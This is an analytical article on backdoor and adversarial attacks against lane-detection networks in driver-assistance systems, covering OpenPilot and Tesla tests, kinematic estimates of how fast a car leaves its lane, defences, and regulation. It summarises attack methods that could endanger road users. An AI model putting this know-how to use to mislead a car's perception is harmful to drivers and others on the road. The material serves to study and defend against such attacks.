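Another approach is to repair the model without first finding the trigger. Pruning removes neurons (the units that compute the values in a feature map) that respond weakly to clean images, since some of them may serve only the backdoor. Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data to gradually remove the false rule.

Han and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from SCNN by pruning up to 400 of the 1,024 neurons in one layer. For the backdoor planted with wrong annotations, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 77.7% on clean images and from 70.5% to 63.4% on images with the trigger. A successful repair would have raised accuracy on triggered images towards the level on clean images, but pruning never raised it by more than 0.2 points. Pruning also failed against the disguised version of the backdoor.

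Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with LaneATT and a backdoor that shifts the detected lanes. Removing 75 of 512 neurons lowered clean accuracy by 5.1 points and attack success by only 2.2 points. Removing 125 made the detector useless, with an accuracy of 30.1%, while attack success was still 62.4%.

Pruning did somewhat better against DBALD, although Liao and colleagues call it largely ineffective. Removing 200 of 512 neurons lowered LaneATT's accuracy on CULane from 74.2% to 69.3% and the success rate of the planted shift from 74.2% to 62.4%. If a failed attack scores about 47% on CULane, pruning removed more than 40% of the attack's real effect.

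Fine-tuning for 50 epochs (passes through the clean data) lowered BadLANE's success rate by 7.4 points and DBALD's by 10.5, to 63.7%. Both attacks still worked, but neither study tested fine-tuning and pruning together.

Han and colleagues tested filtering only on the disguised images. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its surroundings, which should erase the slight changes hidden in the full-size image. They show an example in which the trigger was still present after filtering, but one example isn't enough to establish how well filters work. They also suggest comparing each image with its shrunken version, and cropping or rotating images at random before shrinking them, but they tested neither.

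## From a wrong lane boundary to a wrong steering command

A backdoor or an altered image can move a predicted lane boundary from one frame to the next, but the car takes longer to follow. How far the car strays depends on its speed, how quickly the steering can turn and how many frames in a row are wrong. A simple model of the car's motion gives a good estimate of this distance.

### The kinematic bicycle model

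Engineers often describe a car's motion with the kinematic bicycle model. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, it merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that neither wheel slips sideways. In its simplest form it has three equations:

dx/dt = v cos ψ

dy/dt = v sin ψ

dψ/dt = (v/L) tan δ

Here x and y are the position of the rear axle along and across the road, v is the speed, ψ is the heading relative to the road, and δ is the angle of the front wheels. L is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. The car moves in the direction it points, and it turns faster at a higher speed, with a larger wheel angle, or with a shorter wheelbase. If L is 2.66 metres and the front wheels point 1.67° to the left, the car drives in a circle with a radius of 91 metres.

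*The Hybrid Extended Bicycle* (2023) notes that the bicycle model ignores the body's pitch and roll, as well as the slip angle, which is the difference between the direction a wheel points and the direction it travels. These simplifications mean the model needs only the wheelbase. Sato and Chen point out that more accurate models also require the car's mass, tyre stiffness and air resistance. Their study and the earlier one by Sato and colleagues both use the bicycle model to calculate where the simulated car goes.

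For small angles in radians, tan δ is nearly δ and sin ψ is nearly ψ, so the equations simplify to dψ/dt = vδ/L and dy/dt = vψ.

### One bad frame

OpenPilot 0.7.0 limits the change in steering wheel angle to 1.25° per frame. A typical passenger car has a steering ratio of about 15, so its front wheels turn by at most 0.083°, or 0.00145 radians, per frame.

The bicycle model confirms the figure of 0.3 millimetres that Sato and colleagues give for one bad frame at 45 mph. If the wheels hold a constant angle δ for a time t, the car moves sideways by

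y = v²δt²/(2L) = 20.1² × 0.00145 × 0.05² / (2 × 2.66) ≈ 0.00028 metres.

This assumes that the steering is at the full 1.25° from the start of the frame. But it reaches that angle in five steps, so the car moves only about 0.1 millimetres.

If the steering returns to centre during the next frame, the bad frame also leaves the car's heading off by 0.03°. Without further correction, the car would drift about a centimetre over the next second. A single wrong frame is therefore harmless unless the detector's memory carries the error into later frames.

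### A run of bad frames

Now suppose that every frame calls for a sharp turn to the same side. The steering then turns as fast as the actuator allows, and the angle of the front wheels grows at a constant rate k:

δ = kt

ψ = vkt²/(2L)

y = v²kt³/(6L)

The second line follows from the first by adding up the changes in heading, and the third by adding up the sideways movement. A steering-wheel rate of 25° per second, divided by the steering ratio of 15, gives k = 1.67° per second, or 0.0291 radians per second. At v = 20 m/s, about 45 mph, and with a wheelbase of 2.66 metres, the formula becomes y = 0.73t³.

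| Time | Bad frames | Steering-wheel angle | Heading | Lateral deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 1 | 1.25° | 0.02° | 0.1 mm |
| 0.25 s | 5 | 6.25° | 0.4° | 1 cm |
| 0.5 s | 10 | 12.5° | 1.6° | 9 cm |
| 1 s | 20 | 25° | 6.3° | 73 cm |

In the second half of that one second, the car moves seven times as far sideways as in the first.

By this formula, the car takes about one second to move 0.735 metres sideways, the threshold for a successful attack on a highway. Sato and colleagues set this threshold at half the difference between the width of the lane and the width of the car including its mirrors, (3.6 − 2.13)/2. On local roads, where they assume lanes 2.7 metres wide, it is 0.285 metres. At either threshold, the mirror of a car that started in the middle of the lane has only just reached the boundary, although they describe this as driving out of the lane.

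Because the deviation grows with the cube of time, a stricter limit on the steering rate delays it only slightly. Halving the limit would increase the time to deviate 0.735 metres from 1 second to 1.26 seconds. To increase it to 2.5 seconds, the driver's assumed reaction time, the limit would have to be about 15 times stricter, and the car might then steer too slowly for ordinary bends. Speed has a larger effect. The same deviation takes 0.78 seconds at 65 mph and 1.4 seconds at 28 mph.

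The formula is less reliable at high speed because tyres slip more. *Numerically Stable Dynamic Bicycle Model for Discrete-time Control* (2020) reports that a model that includes tyre forces reduces prediction error by up to 49% compared with the kinematic model. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) gives the rule of thumb that the kinematic model is valid while sideways acceleration stays below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is gravitational acceleration. On dry asphalt, where μ is close to 1, this limit is about 4.9 m/s².

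In the example at 20 m/s, the sideways acceleration v²δ/L reaches 4.4 m/s² after one second, which is just within the limit. At 65 mph the car exceeds the limit after about half a second, well before it has moved 0.735 metres sideways, and on a wet road it would do so sooner. The bicycle model's highway results are therefore rough, and a real car would probably turn somewhat less sharply than the model predicts.

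### How the car's own movement changes the error

The formula assumes that the controller keeps commanding more steering. Whether it does depends on how the predicted lane changes as the car moves.

If the detector places both boundaries 0.4 metres too far left on the road, the car moves 0.4 metres to the left and then drives straight on, because it is now centred in the predicted lane. Apart from some overshoot, the deviation never exceeds 0.4 metres, however many frames contain this error.

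A shift by a fixed number of pixels works differently because it moves with the camera. In the earlier example, the 60-pixel shift that BadLANE plants is 0.96 metres at a point 20 metres ahead. If the controller always steers towards the point on the midline at that distance, the car keeps moving left until the point lies straight ahead, which leaves the car 0.96 metres from the lane centre. If the controller aimed for a point 30 metres ahead, the car would end up 1.44 metres off.

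A partly misled detector may also detect more of the true lane as the car drifts, allowing the controller to steer the car back. Open-loop tests capture none of these effects.

### Eighty simulated attacks on OpenPilot

Sato and colleagues tested OpenPilot 0.7.0 in a closed loop with recordings from Comma2k19, a collection of drives between San Jose and San Francisco. They chose 40 clips of 10 seconds each, half from highways and half from local roads, all without a vehicle close ahead. They attacked each clip once to the left and once to the right, for a total of 80 scenarios. The attacker had white-box access and could alter part of the road surface, within limits that made the alteration look like ordinary dirt.

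The researchers measured lateral deviation from the path driven without an attack, and an attack had to reach the threshold within 2.5 seconds.

With the strictest limit on appearance, 78 of 80 attacks (97.5%) succeeded. With two looser limits, all of them did. Successful attacks took between 0.89 and 0.90 seconds on average to succeed.

These times are close to the shortest the steering allows. If the car drove at 65 mph on highways and 45 mph on local roads, the formula gives minimum times of 0.78 and 0.73 seconds. The attacks must therefore have kept the steering turning near its maximum rate most of the time.

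They could do so because the researchers optimized them over a sequence of frames, accounting for how each steering movement changed the next image. An attack optimized for a single frame succeeded in at most half of the scenarios, although it could alter the same part of the road.

The experiment used the same motion model to create the attacks and to judge them, which is a weakness. The researchers cite an average error of 0.08 metres for this model when it predicts the car's position every tenth of a second, so they repeated the test with random errors added to the car's movement. Even when the car's path differed from the planned one by a metre on average, 95% of the attacks succeeded. The attacks are therefore unlikely to depend on an exact prediction of the path, but random errors don't reproduce the way tyres slip in a sharp turn.

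Sato and colleagues took the 2.5-second figure from a Californian handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act. The figure is for braking in a car that the driver is steering, but they argue that people take longer when automation is steering. They cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working.

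A driver who found the road surface suspicious could take over before the car began to turn. In an online survey, the researchers showed 100 people still images from a simulated approach. Fewer than a quarter said they would take over before the attack took effect, even with the most visible alteration. People might decide differently in a moving car.

### Simulated collisions

The researchers also connected OpenPilot 0.6.6, a slightly older version, to the driving simulator LGSVL. This simulator calculates how the tyres interact with the road, so it doesn't depend on the bicycle model. In one scene, the car drove at 65 mph beside a concrete barrier. In the other, it drove at 45 mph on a local road with a truck approaching in the opposite lane.

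| Scene | Lane width | Average largest deviation | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway with barrier | 3.6 m | 0.76 m | 0.97 s |
| Local road with truck | 2.7 m | 0.55 m | 1.36 s |

The attack caused a collision in every run. Without it, the car strayed by no more than 1.8 centimetres on average. The number of runs is unclear because the text describes 18 starting positions with ten repetitions each, or 180 runs per scene, but the results table lists 100.

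On the highway, the time to success was about a quarter longer than the formula's minimum of 0.78 seconds. On the local road, it was nearly twice the minimum. Both times were still well below 2.5 seconds. The 100% collision rate also reflects the choice of scenes, since every scene had something to hit right next to the lane.

### Replaying the attack in a real car

Sato and colleagues then installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it on a little-used dead-end road at 28 mph, the lowest speed at which the system would engage. They placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane. They replaced the detector's output with a sequence of wrong lane boundaries recorded in the simulator, rather than altering the road.

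The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the replayed attack, five times with its front and five times with its side. It touched none of them in ten trials without the attack.

Other safety features did not prevent the collisions. The lane departure warning stayed silent because it used the same wrong lane boundaries as the steering. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The automatic emergency brake never engaged. The researchers suspect that Toyota set it to engage only when a collision was almost certain. Cardboard boxes at the edge of the car's path may also be harder for its sensors to recognize than another vehicle.

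The trials show that OpenPilot's controller will steer a real car out of its lane when given wrong lane geometry. They don't test whether the camera would have produced that geometry. The replayed boundaries also didn't change with the car's actual position, so the lane detector could not recover.

In a separate experiment, the researchers placed OpenPilot's own camera in front of a miniature road with a printed version of the attack. The system's desired steering angle was 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° they had calculated. Without the attack, it was 0.9° to the right. At OpenPilot's maximum rate, the steering would take almost a second to reach 24.5°. The desired angle under attack stayed between 20° and 25° in 12 lighting conditions, but the camera was stationary for each measurement.

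No experiment in the study tested the two halves together by having a car drive over an altered road. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and add that they tested only one production system. The success rates were measured on OpenPilot software from 2019, and later versions work differently.

### Two metrics for driving

Sato and Chen's End-to-End Lateral Deviation metric is the largest deviation from the lane centre in their closed-loop tests, measured over 20 frames, or one second. Because the deviation is relative to the lane centre, it is not zero even without an attack.

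Calculating it takes too long for use during training, because each frame depends on the steering in all earlier ones. Sato and Chen therefore propose a cheaper substitute, the Per-Frame Simulated Lateral Deviation metric. The car follows the predicted lane for a single frame. After that, it follows the true lane centre, so the simulation needs no more images. The metric is

(1/T_p) × max |L̃_t − C_t| for 1 ≤ t ≤ T_p,

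where L̃_t is the simulated sideways position of the car, C_t is that of the lane centre and T_p is the number of simulated frames. For their main results T_p is 10, or half a second.

Under attack, the per-frame metric correlates with the end-to-end deviation at 0.93 to 0.97, depending on the detector. Without an attack, the correlations range from 0.38 to 0.93. The design of the experiment probably explains part of the close match under attack. To calculate the metric for a later frame, Sato and Chen first simulate the attacked drive up to that point. If the car has already strayed by 40 centimetres, the metric starts from there and includes much of the deviation it is supposed to predict.

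The reported values also don't fit the formula. They range from 0.42 to 0.80 metres under attack. If these were already divided by T_p = 10, the car would have been 4 to 8 metres from the lane centre, but the average end-to-end deviation was less than a metre. The published figures most likely leave out the division, which wouldn't affect the correlations.

### Four detectors in 100 scenarios

Existing datasets had either lane annotations or driving data, so Sato and Chen created Comma2k19-LD by annotating 100 one-second clips (2,000 frames) from Comma2k19. The car was driving faster than 30 mph in every clip. With white-box access to each detector, they directed the attack to the left in 50 clips and to the right in the other 50. The detectors were trained on TuSimple, and the controller came from OpenPilot 0.6.6.

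The table shows the average TuSimple accuracy and the average of the largest deviation within one second.

| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Deviation, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Deviation, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 m | 59% | 0.38 m |
| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 m | 68% | 0.48 m |
| Ultra Fast | 92% | 0.18 m | 60% | 0.58 m |
| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 m | 51% | 0.72 m |

Without an attack, the car stays about equally close to the lane centre with all four detectors, even though PolyLaneNet's accuracy is 15 points below SCNN's. Sato and Chen derived the true lane centre from the path of a human driver, who may not have kept exactly to the middle, and this may account for part of the remaining 0.2-metre deviation.

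The attack roughly doubles the deviation with PolyLaneNet and more than triples it with LaneATT. Even with LaneATT, the average deviation is slightly below the 0.735 metres at which a car would touch the boundary of a highway lane. But the measurement ends after one second, when the deviation is growing fastest.

Further training on other Comma2k19 clips, with OpenPilot's predictions as annotations, changed the detectors' ranking under attack. It also improved normal driving, but it did not make the detectors harder to mislead. Without an attack, PolyLaneNet's accuracy rose from 78% to 93% and its deviation fell from 0.20 to 0.13 metres, while LaneATT's deviation fell from 0.21 to 0.14 metres. Deviation under attack rose from 0.38 to 0.54 metres for PolyLaneNet and by 0.04 metres each for SCNN and Ultra Fast, and hardly changed for LaneATT.

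### What the correlations mean

For each detector, Sato and Chen calculated the correlation between accuracy and deviation over the 100 scenarios. A correlation of 1 means the two quantities rise together in a straight line, −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Detector | Correlation, no attack | Correlation, attack |
|---|---|---|
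| PolyLaneNet | −0.60 | −0.27 |
| SCNN | −0.65 | −0.13 |
| Ultra Fast | −0.58 | −0.24 |
| LaneATT | −0.57 | 0.08 |

They take the strong negative correlations without an attack to mean that accuracy is misleading, and suggest that recent gains in accuracy may have made driving worse. This misreads the sign. High accuracy and low deviation are both good, so a negative correlation is what a useful accuracy metric should produce. Suppose a detector has an accuracy of 95% and a deviation of 0.1 metres in one clip, 90% and 0.2 metres in another, and 85% and 0.3 metres in a third. The correlation is −1, and accuracy ranks the clips perfectly from lowest to highest deviation.

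The values around −0.6 therefore mean that, for a given detector, the car tends to stay closer to the lane centre in scenarios with higher accuracy. The relationship is only moderate, since the squared correlations show that accuracy accounts for 32% to 42% of the variation in deviation. After further training, PolyLaneNet and LaneATT became more accurate and the car also drove better with them, which is consistent with this reading.

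The results under attack are much stronger evidence against the usual metrics, because accuracy then accounts for at most 7% of the variation in deviation. Three of the four correlations between accuracy and deviation are negative, and those for PolyLaneNet and Ultra Fast are statistically significant, although Sato and Chen describe the correlations as slightly positive and not significant. All four are too weak to be of practical use. The F1 score is no better, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.06.

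This is plausible because accuracy ignores the size and direction of errors above 20 pixels. Without an attack, large errors are uncommon, so the number of wrong points is a fair guide. An attack produces many large errors, and the car's path then depends on whether the two boundaries move together.

The confusion over the sign also affects the search for better thresholds. For scenarios without an attack, the table labels a tolerance of 5 pixels and a matching threshold of 0.9 as the best settings because they give the highest correlations between F1 and deviation. These correlations range from −0.24 to 0.10, so F1 gives almost no information about driving at these settings. The search therefore doesn't rule out that F1 would predict driving better at other thresholds.

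The mismatch between the detectors' accuracy and driving performance under attack supports Sato and Chen more directly, but with only four detectors, one unusual result can change the whole ranking.

### Controllers that overrule the network

In the systems above, the controller accepts the predicted lane as correct. Wong, Li and colleagues tested systems with additional checks in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). They used the CARLA simulator to attack three driving agents, which are complete programs that turn sensor data into driving commands. Researchers had submitted these agents, NEAT, TCP and Rails, to a public competition.

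The attacker had white-box access to the network that processes the camera images, but not to the controller, the GPS data or any other part of the agent. They tried either to stop the car or to steer it out of its lane. The networks predict the steering and braking directly or, in most newer agents, a series of points for the car to follow, without detecting lanes as a separate step.

Some attacks misled the network without making the car drive dangerously. The agents NEAT and TCP compare the predicted points with the next GPS target on the route. If the two differ too much, the agent steers towards the GPS target instead. The proportional-integral-derivative controllers could also counteract a manipulated prediction. Attacks meant to stop the car often worked on several agents, whereas steering attacks needed more adaptation to each one.

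A GPS rule helps because, unlike OpenPilot's predicted driving path, it doesn't depend on the camera image. Seven of the nine open-source agents that Wong and colleagues list use GPS targets, but these are research programs with no known use in real cars. The route in the simulator is exact. On a real road, an ordinary GPS position can be off by several metres, too coarse to detect that a car has strayed 0.7 metres from the lane centre. Wong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which GPS rules caused mistakes during normal driving.

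### A steering network as the weak point

The later stages can also make a system easier to attack. In the University of Waterloo master's thesis *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, Dinashi (2026) examined a lane-keeping system with two networks in CARLA. One detects the lane, and the other predicts the steering angle from the detected lane and the camera image.

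The attacks used the one-step gradient method and its repeated version, with white-box access and a limit on how much each pixel could change. Dinashi applied them at different points in the system to find out whether the lane network or the steering network caused the failures. In one version, the steering network also received the image altered to mislead the lane network. The closed-loop tests measured how often an attack succeeded and how long the car took to fail.

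Small changes aimed at the steering network quickly made the car fail, whereas attacks on the lane network needed much larger changes for a comparable effect. On recorded inputs, the attacks increased the steering error by orders of magnitude, while random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

The result makes sense because an attack on the steering network can target the steering angle directly, while an attack on the lane network has to produce an error that the next stage does not correct.

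The finding doesn't apply to OpenPilot 0.7.0, whose controller is an optimization procedure that doesn't take the image as input. It is more relevant to designs in which a network also controls the steering. The attacks were digital, so the attacker would also need access to the data inside the car.

Dinashi then trained the steering network on attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. The network became much less sensitive to gradient-based attacks, and the car drove more safely in the closed-loop tests. The abstract gives no figures for these improvements, and the university has embargoed the full text for two years.

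## Tests on production cars and what driving systems use now

Most of the attack results so far come from recordings, simulators and model cars, but two research teams have also misled the lane perception of production Teslas. Both tests are old, and driving software has changed a great deal since. OpenPilot no longer steers by lane lines, and Tesla has published little about how its current network uses them.

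### A false lane at an intersection

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes three attacks on a Tesla Model S with Autopilot software 2018.6.1. One switched on the wipers in dry weather, one took over the steering with a gamepad, which required hacking the car first, and one misled lane detection. The lane attack needed no access to the victim's car, although the researchers had to reverse-engineer their own car's software to develop it.

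At the time, Autopilot used one large network for many tasks. For lanes, the network returned a score map, so Autopilot's lane detector was segmentation-based. The software blurred the map, searched it for lanes along a virtual grid, placed control points for the curves and filtered out results that looked false. It then combined the remaining lanes with road edges and lanes from earlier frames in a local map, which the controller used to steer.

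Researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to hide a real lane boundary. In digital tests, heavy changes to the image erased the boundary, but milder ones barely affected the output. On a real road, they made the left boundary disappear from the car's display, but only with an alteration they thought would alert the driver. The lab concluded that lane detection was robust against this kind of attack, perhaps because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden markings. That conclusion goes a little far, because a search can miss attacks that exist, as Sato and Chen's results for PolyLaneNet show.

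Creating a false boundary was much easier. Small marks that the researchers considered inconspicuous were enough for the network to detect a lane with high confidence, and the false lane passed the software's own filter. A network that learns to continue a boundary from a few fragments of paint may also detect a boundary where there are only a few small marks, which could explain both findings.

For the driving test, the researchers chose an intersection, where the painted lines stop and the car has to continue without them. With Autosteer on, the car took the marks for the continuation of its lane. It then mistook a boundary that should have been on its left for its right-hand boundary, and drove into the oncoming lane. Sato and Chen warn of similar confusion between neighbouring lanes, which is most dangerous when the next lane carries oncoming traffic. According to the lab, the car's driving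 decision depended only on the lanes its cameras detected, and nothing checked whether the lane led the wrong way.

Tesla did not dispute the result but called the attack "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. In its reply about the gamepad, Tesla said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the report.

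### The peer-reviewed study from 2021

*Too Good to Be Safe*, by Jing, Tang and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Tencent lab, gives a fuller account of the false-lane attack. The study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, but the test car was again a Model S with software 2018.6.1 and hardware version 2.5. The study therefore adds detail about the 2018 Autopilot but doesn't show how the version on sale in 2021 would have behaved.

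The attacker in this study owns a car of the same model as the victim's but knows nothing about its lane network. A search program repeatedly altered the camera image and read the resulting lane map, looking for a change that was hard to see but produced a clear false lane. The researchers call this a black-box attack because it uses no gradients. But they had to extract the lane map from closed software, which an attacker could not do just by driving the car and watching.

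The researchers tried the search on five camera images, one of them from an underground garage. Autopilot detected no lane on the chosen side in any of the original images, but it detected one in all five after the search altered them. The score, which depends on how visible the false lane and the alteration are, ranged from 108 to 579, so the attack worked much better in some scenes than in others. The network also detected the false lane on a real road surface as the car approached, in both bright and dark conditions.

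In the driving test, the car crossed an intersection with Autosteer on, at an average speed above 40 km/h. It swerved 5.1 metres to the left and continued in the oncoming lane. That is about seven times the deviation that counted as a success in the highway tests on OpenPilot 0.7.0. Jing and colleagues describe one drive and give no success rate. Because the painted lines stop at an intersection, the test shows that the car can follow a false lane where real lines are missing, but not that it would follow one beside a real line.

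Jing and colleagues calculate that the car took only 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres sideways, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds they allow for a driver to react. This can't be right. A car that starts out driving straight would need a sideways acceleration of

2 × 5.1 / 0.918² ≈ 12.1 m/s²,

which is more than ordinary tyres can provide even on dry asphalt. The figure fits a car that travels at 30° to the road from the first instant, so they probably left out the time it takes to turn. At a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², which is already a hard swerve, 5.1 metres would take 1.6 seconds, or 2.3 seconds if the car also straightened up at the end.

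A quick driver could therefore have started to react before the car was fully in the oncoming lane. But the danger begins earlier, because at the same acceleration the car covers the first metre in only 0.7 seconds. The researchers' number is wrong, but they are right that the driver has little time.

Tesla confirmed to Jing and colleagues that the attack could change the car's behaviour, and repeated that drivers must pay full attention while Autosteer is on. It did not mention any plan for a fix.

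### Projected lanes

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues study "phantoms", flat images that a driver-assistance system mistakenly detects as real objects. They used projectors and digital billboards to show images of pedestrians and road signs to a Tesla Model X and to the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device. The Tesla braked, and the Mobileye device gave false notifications.

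They also projected a lane that veered towards the other side of the road, and a Model X with hardware 2.5 followed it towards oncoming traffic, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, a 2020 press report on the research. Threatpost gives no software version, speed, distance or number of trials, so the test is weaker evidence than the 5.1-metre swerve.

Jing and colleagues object that projected lanes work only in the dark and that a driver can easily notice them. Both points seem fair, but a projection leaves no evidence on the road once the projector is off, which is an advantage for an attacker.

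The researchers were in contact with both companies from May to October 2019. By their account, Mobileye answered that there was no vulnerability, because a sign-recognition system should accept an image of a sign. Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's configuration by switching on an experimental stop-sign function. The researchers say this did not affect the steering. In the answers they report, neither company addressed the projected lane.

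Mobileye's argument applies even more strongly to lanes than to signs. Another sensor could in principle detect that a projected pedestrian lacks depth, but depth can't distinguish a projected lane line from real paint, because both are flat.

### OpenPilot no longer steers by lane lines

OpenPilot 0.7.0 followed a path based mainly on the midline between two detected lane boundaries. Its developer, comma.ai, has since gradually replaced this method. According to the 2026 release notes *openpilot 0.11*, the company began shipping end-to-end trained models that did not refer to lane lines in 2021. In end-to-end training, a network learns driving decisions directly from images, without a hand-written rule such as "follow the midline". A later release made this approach the default for steering.

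The network still predicted a path that a human might drive, and model predictive control worked out how to get onto it. Later, comma.ai removed this controller from the steering software in the car but still used it in training to calculate the correct answers. In 2025, *openpilot 0.10* replaced it in training with a world model, a large network that predicts what the camera will see next if the car steers or accelerates in a certain way. During training, the world model also has information about the future of each drive, which it uses to suggest actions that the smaller driving network learns to copy.

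In version 0.11, the training videos also come from the world model, which has 2 billion weights and was trained on 2.5 million minutes (almost five years) of driving video. The driving network in the car uses the last two seconds of images, at five frames a second.

OpenPilot still detects lane lines and road edges, but version 0.11 uses them only for the display. Of the predictions in this group, only those about the car ahead can still affect driving, as a fallback.

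An attack that moves only the displayed lane lines would therefore leave the car on course. But road markings may still affect the steering, because the network learned from people who steer by painted lines and has probably learned to respond to them too. A false line might then pull the car off course even if the display showed the lane correctly, so a test would have to measure the steering.

Removing the controller may also make one kind of attack easier. Sato and colleagues bent the desired path because model predictive control kept them from targeting the steering angle directly. The newer network outputs an action, which for steering is the desired curvature of the car's path. An attacker with white-box access could calculate

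∂(curvature)/∂(image)

and use the curvature itself as the objective. Limits on how fast the steering can turn would still delay the effect. Whether such an attack would succeed more often than the old one is a question for experiments, and the release notes contain none on manipulated roads.

They do describe training against ordinary disturbances. The simulation adds random errors to the steering and the car's sideways acceleration, and delays the car's responses, so that the network learns to correct for them. In one demonstration, it pushes the car a metre to the side and then lets the network steer back. This is useful practice for returning to the lane, but the network receives accurate images of the road throughout the demonstration. An attacked car would receive misleading images for as long as the altered area stayed in view.

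### What is known about Tesla's current software

Tesla began releasing version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software to a first group of customers on 21 November 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). Despite the software's name, the driver still has to supervise it. Most of what outsiders know about this version comes from the release notes and posts by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive.

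According to the notes relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Tesla Rolls Out “GTA-Style” Reality View For Full Self-Driving* (2026), the network's vision encoder learned from millions of internet videos. Tesla credits it with a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, but this is the company's own figure and isn't specific to misleading lane markings. It is also unclear from the listed changes whether the network computes lane boundaries before deciding how to steer.

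The new display makes this harder to find out. In 2019, the Tencent researchers could see on the car's screen that the left boundary had disappeared. Version 15 replaces such direct signals from the model with a video of the surroundings, which Musk says another network generates in real time. A line in this video is therefore poor evidence that the driving network has detected a lane there.

Tesla responded to the lane attacks by saying that an attentive driver can override the car. Version 15 extends camera monitoring of the driver's attention to more people wearing hats and sunglasses, but it also makes the monitoring less strict in the driving profiles for higher speeds, where a wrong steering command moves the car sideways sooner.

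Other functions in a Tesla still depend on lane markings. According to the *Lane Assist* page of the Model X manual, the steering wheel vibrates if a front wheel passes over a dashed line. In another setting, the car steers itself back when it crosses such a line into the next lane or approaches the edge of the road. A false line could in principle trigger these functions while a person is driving, but the page doesn't describe how the car detects lanes.

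The tests on the Model S and Model X don't establish how an end-to-end network would respond. The closest evidence comes from Wong and colleagues' simulator tests on driving agents that don't detect lanes as a separate step. Those agents are research programs, so the results are only a rough guide to how OpenPilot or Tesla's system would behave.

### Lanes in three dimensions

Systems that still compute lane geometry increasingly do so in road coordinates. Projecting curves from the image onto a road assumed to be flat misplaces their points if the real road rises.

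Suppose the camera is h metres above the road, and a point ahead lies Δ metres higher than a flat road would. The projection then multiplies both its distance and its sideways position by

h / (h − Δ).

If the camera is 1.5 metres above the ground and the road has risen 30 centimetres after 30 metres, the factor is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25. The point 30 metres ahead then seems to be 37.5 metres away, and a lane boundary 1.8 metres to the side seems to be 2.25 metres away.

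On a straight road, a centred car would still find the midline in the right place, because both boundaries move outwards equally, but on a bend it would misplace the midline. If the true midline is 2 metres to the left at a distance of 30 metres, the bend has a radius of about 225 metres. After projection, the point is 2.5 metres to the left at 37.5 metres, which corresponds to a gentler bend with a radius of about 281 metres. A controller that used this point would steer too little.

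A three-dimensional lane detector avoids the flat-road assumption by predicting the height of each point as well as its distance and sideways position. It needs training images with annotated heights, which datasets such as OpenLane provide. Representing hills more accurately doesn't make the detector resistant to false lines, which might also change the predicted height. Sato and Chen's experiments couldn't measure this effect because SCNN, LaneATT and the other detectors they tested don't predict height.

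### Maps built from several cameras

Networks for online map construction, such as MapTR, also work in road coordinates. They typically combine the features from all cameras into one view from above, which includes the road beside and behind the car, whereas a lane detector with one camera uses only the view ahead.

More context does not always help. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* finds that online map construction models are biased towards symmetric roads. Where a road forks or merges, they often predict a straight boundary that mirrors the opposite one. The study attributes this bias to an imbalance in the training data, the models' architecture and the way they represent map elements.

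At an exit on the right, the right boundary curves away while the left one continues straight. If the model misses the curve and draws the right boundary as a mirror image of the left, the map shows a closed edge across the exit. A car that needs to take the exit then has no route, while a car that stays on the road may be unaffected. The attacks in the study exploit this existing error by blinding a camera or using an adversarial patch. The study's claim to be the first vulnerability assessment of such models seems plausible, since it dates only from September 2025.

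Inferring a hidden lane boundary from the opposite one can also protect the car. *TwinIR*, from August 2026, reports that earlier attacks can fail because an untouched boundary preserves the original shape of the road. Its own attack uses a second point on that boundary only where it helps. The opposite boundary is a good guide to a hidden one on an ordinary road but a bad one at a fork. The same model can therefore be easier to mislead in some places than in others, and an average over a whole dataset would hide the difference.

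The 2025 study's checks on planned routes are closer to driving than a benchmark score is, but they don't show how a car would move. *TwinIR* stresses that success on digital images does not necessarily carry over to the physical world or to driving. MapTR and similar networks are research models, so these attacks don't directly show what a car on sale would do.

### Attacks on public roads and the rules for carmakers

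No malicious lane attack on a public road appears to be on record, but the explicit statements about this are old. Tesla said in 2019 that no customer had been affected, and Threatpost quoted the phantom-attack researchers in 2020 as saying that nobody had yet encountered such attacks in the wild. The lack of reports is also fairly weak evidence that no attack has happened. A projected lane leaves no trace, and if a car ends up in the wrong lane, investigators may blame the driver or an ordinary software error.

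UN rules deal with the problem only in general terms. UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires carmakers to assess and reduce the risks to each vehicle type and to monitor for attacks, but it doesn't prescribe a test with misleading lane markings. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. These systems must check that the driver is paying attention and warn them if not. Like Tesla's replies, this relies on the driver to correct a wrong steering command in time.

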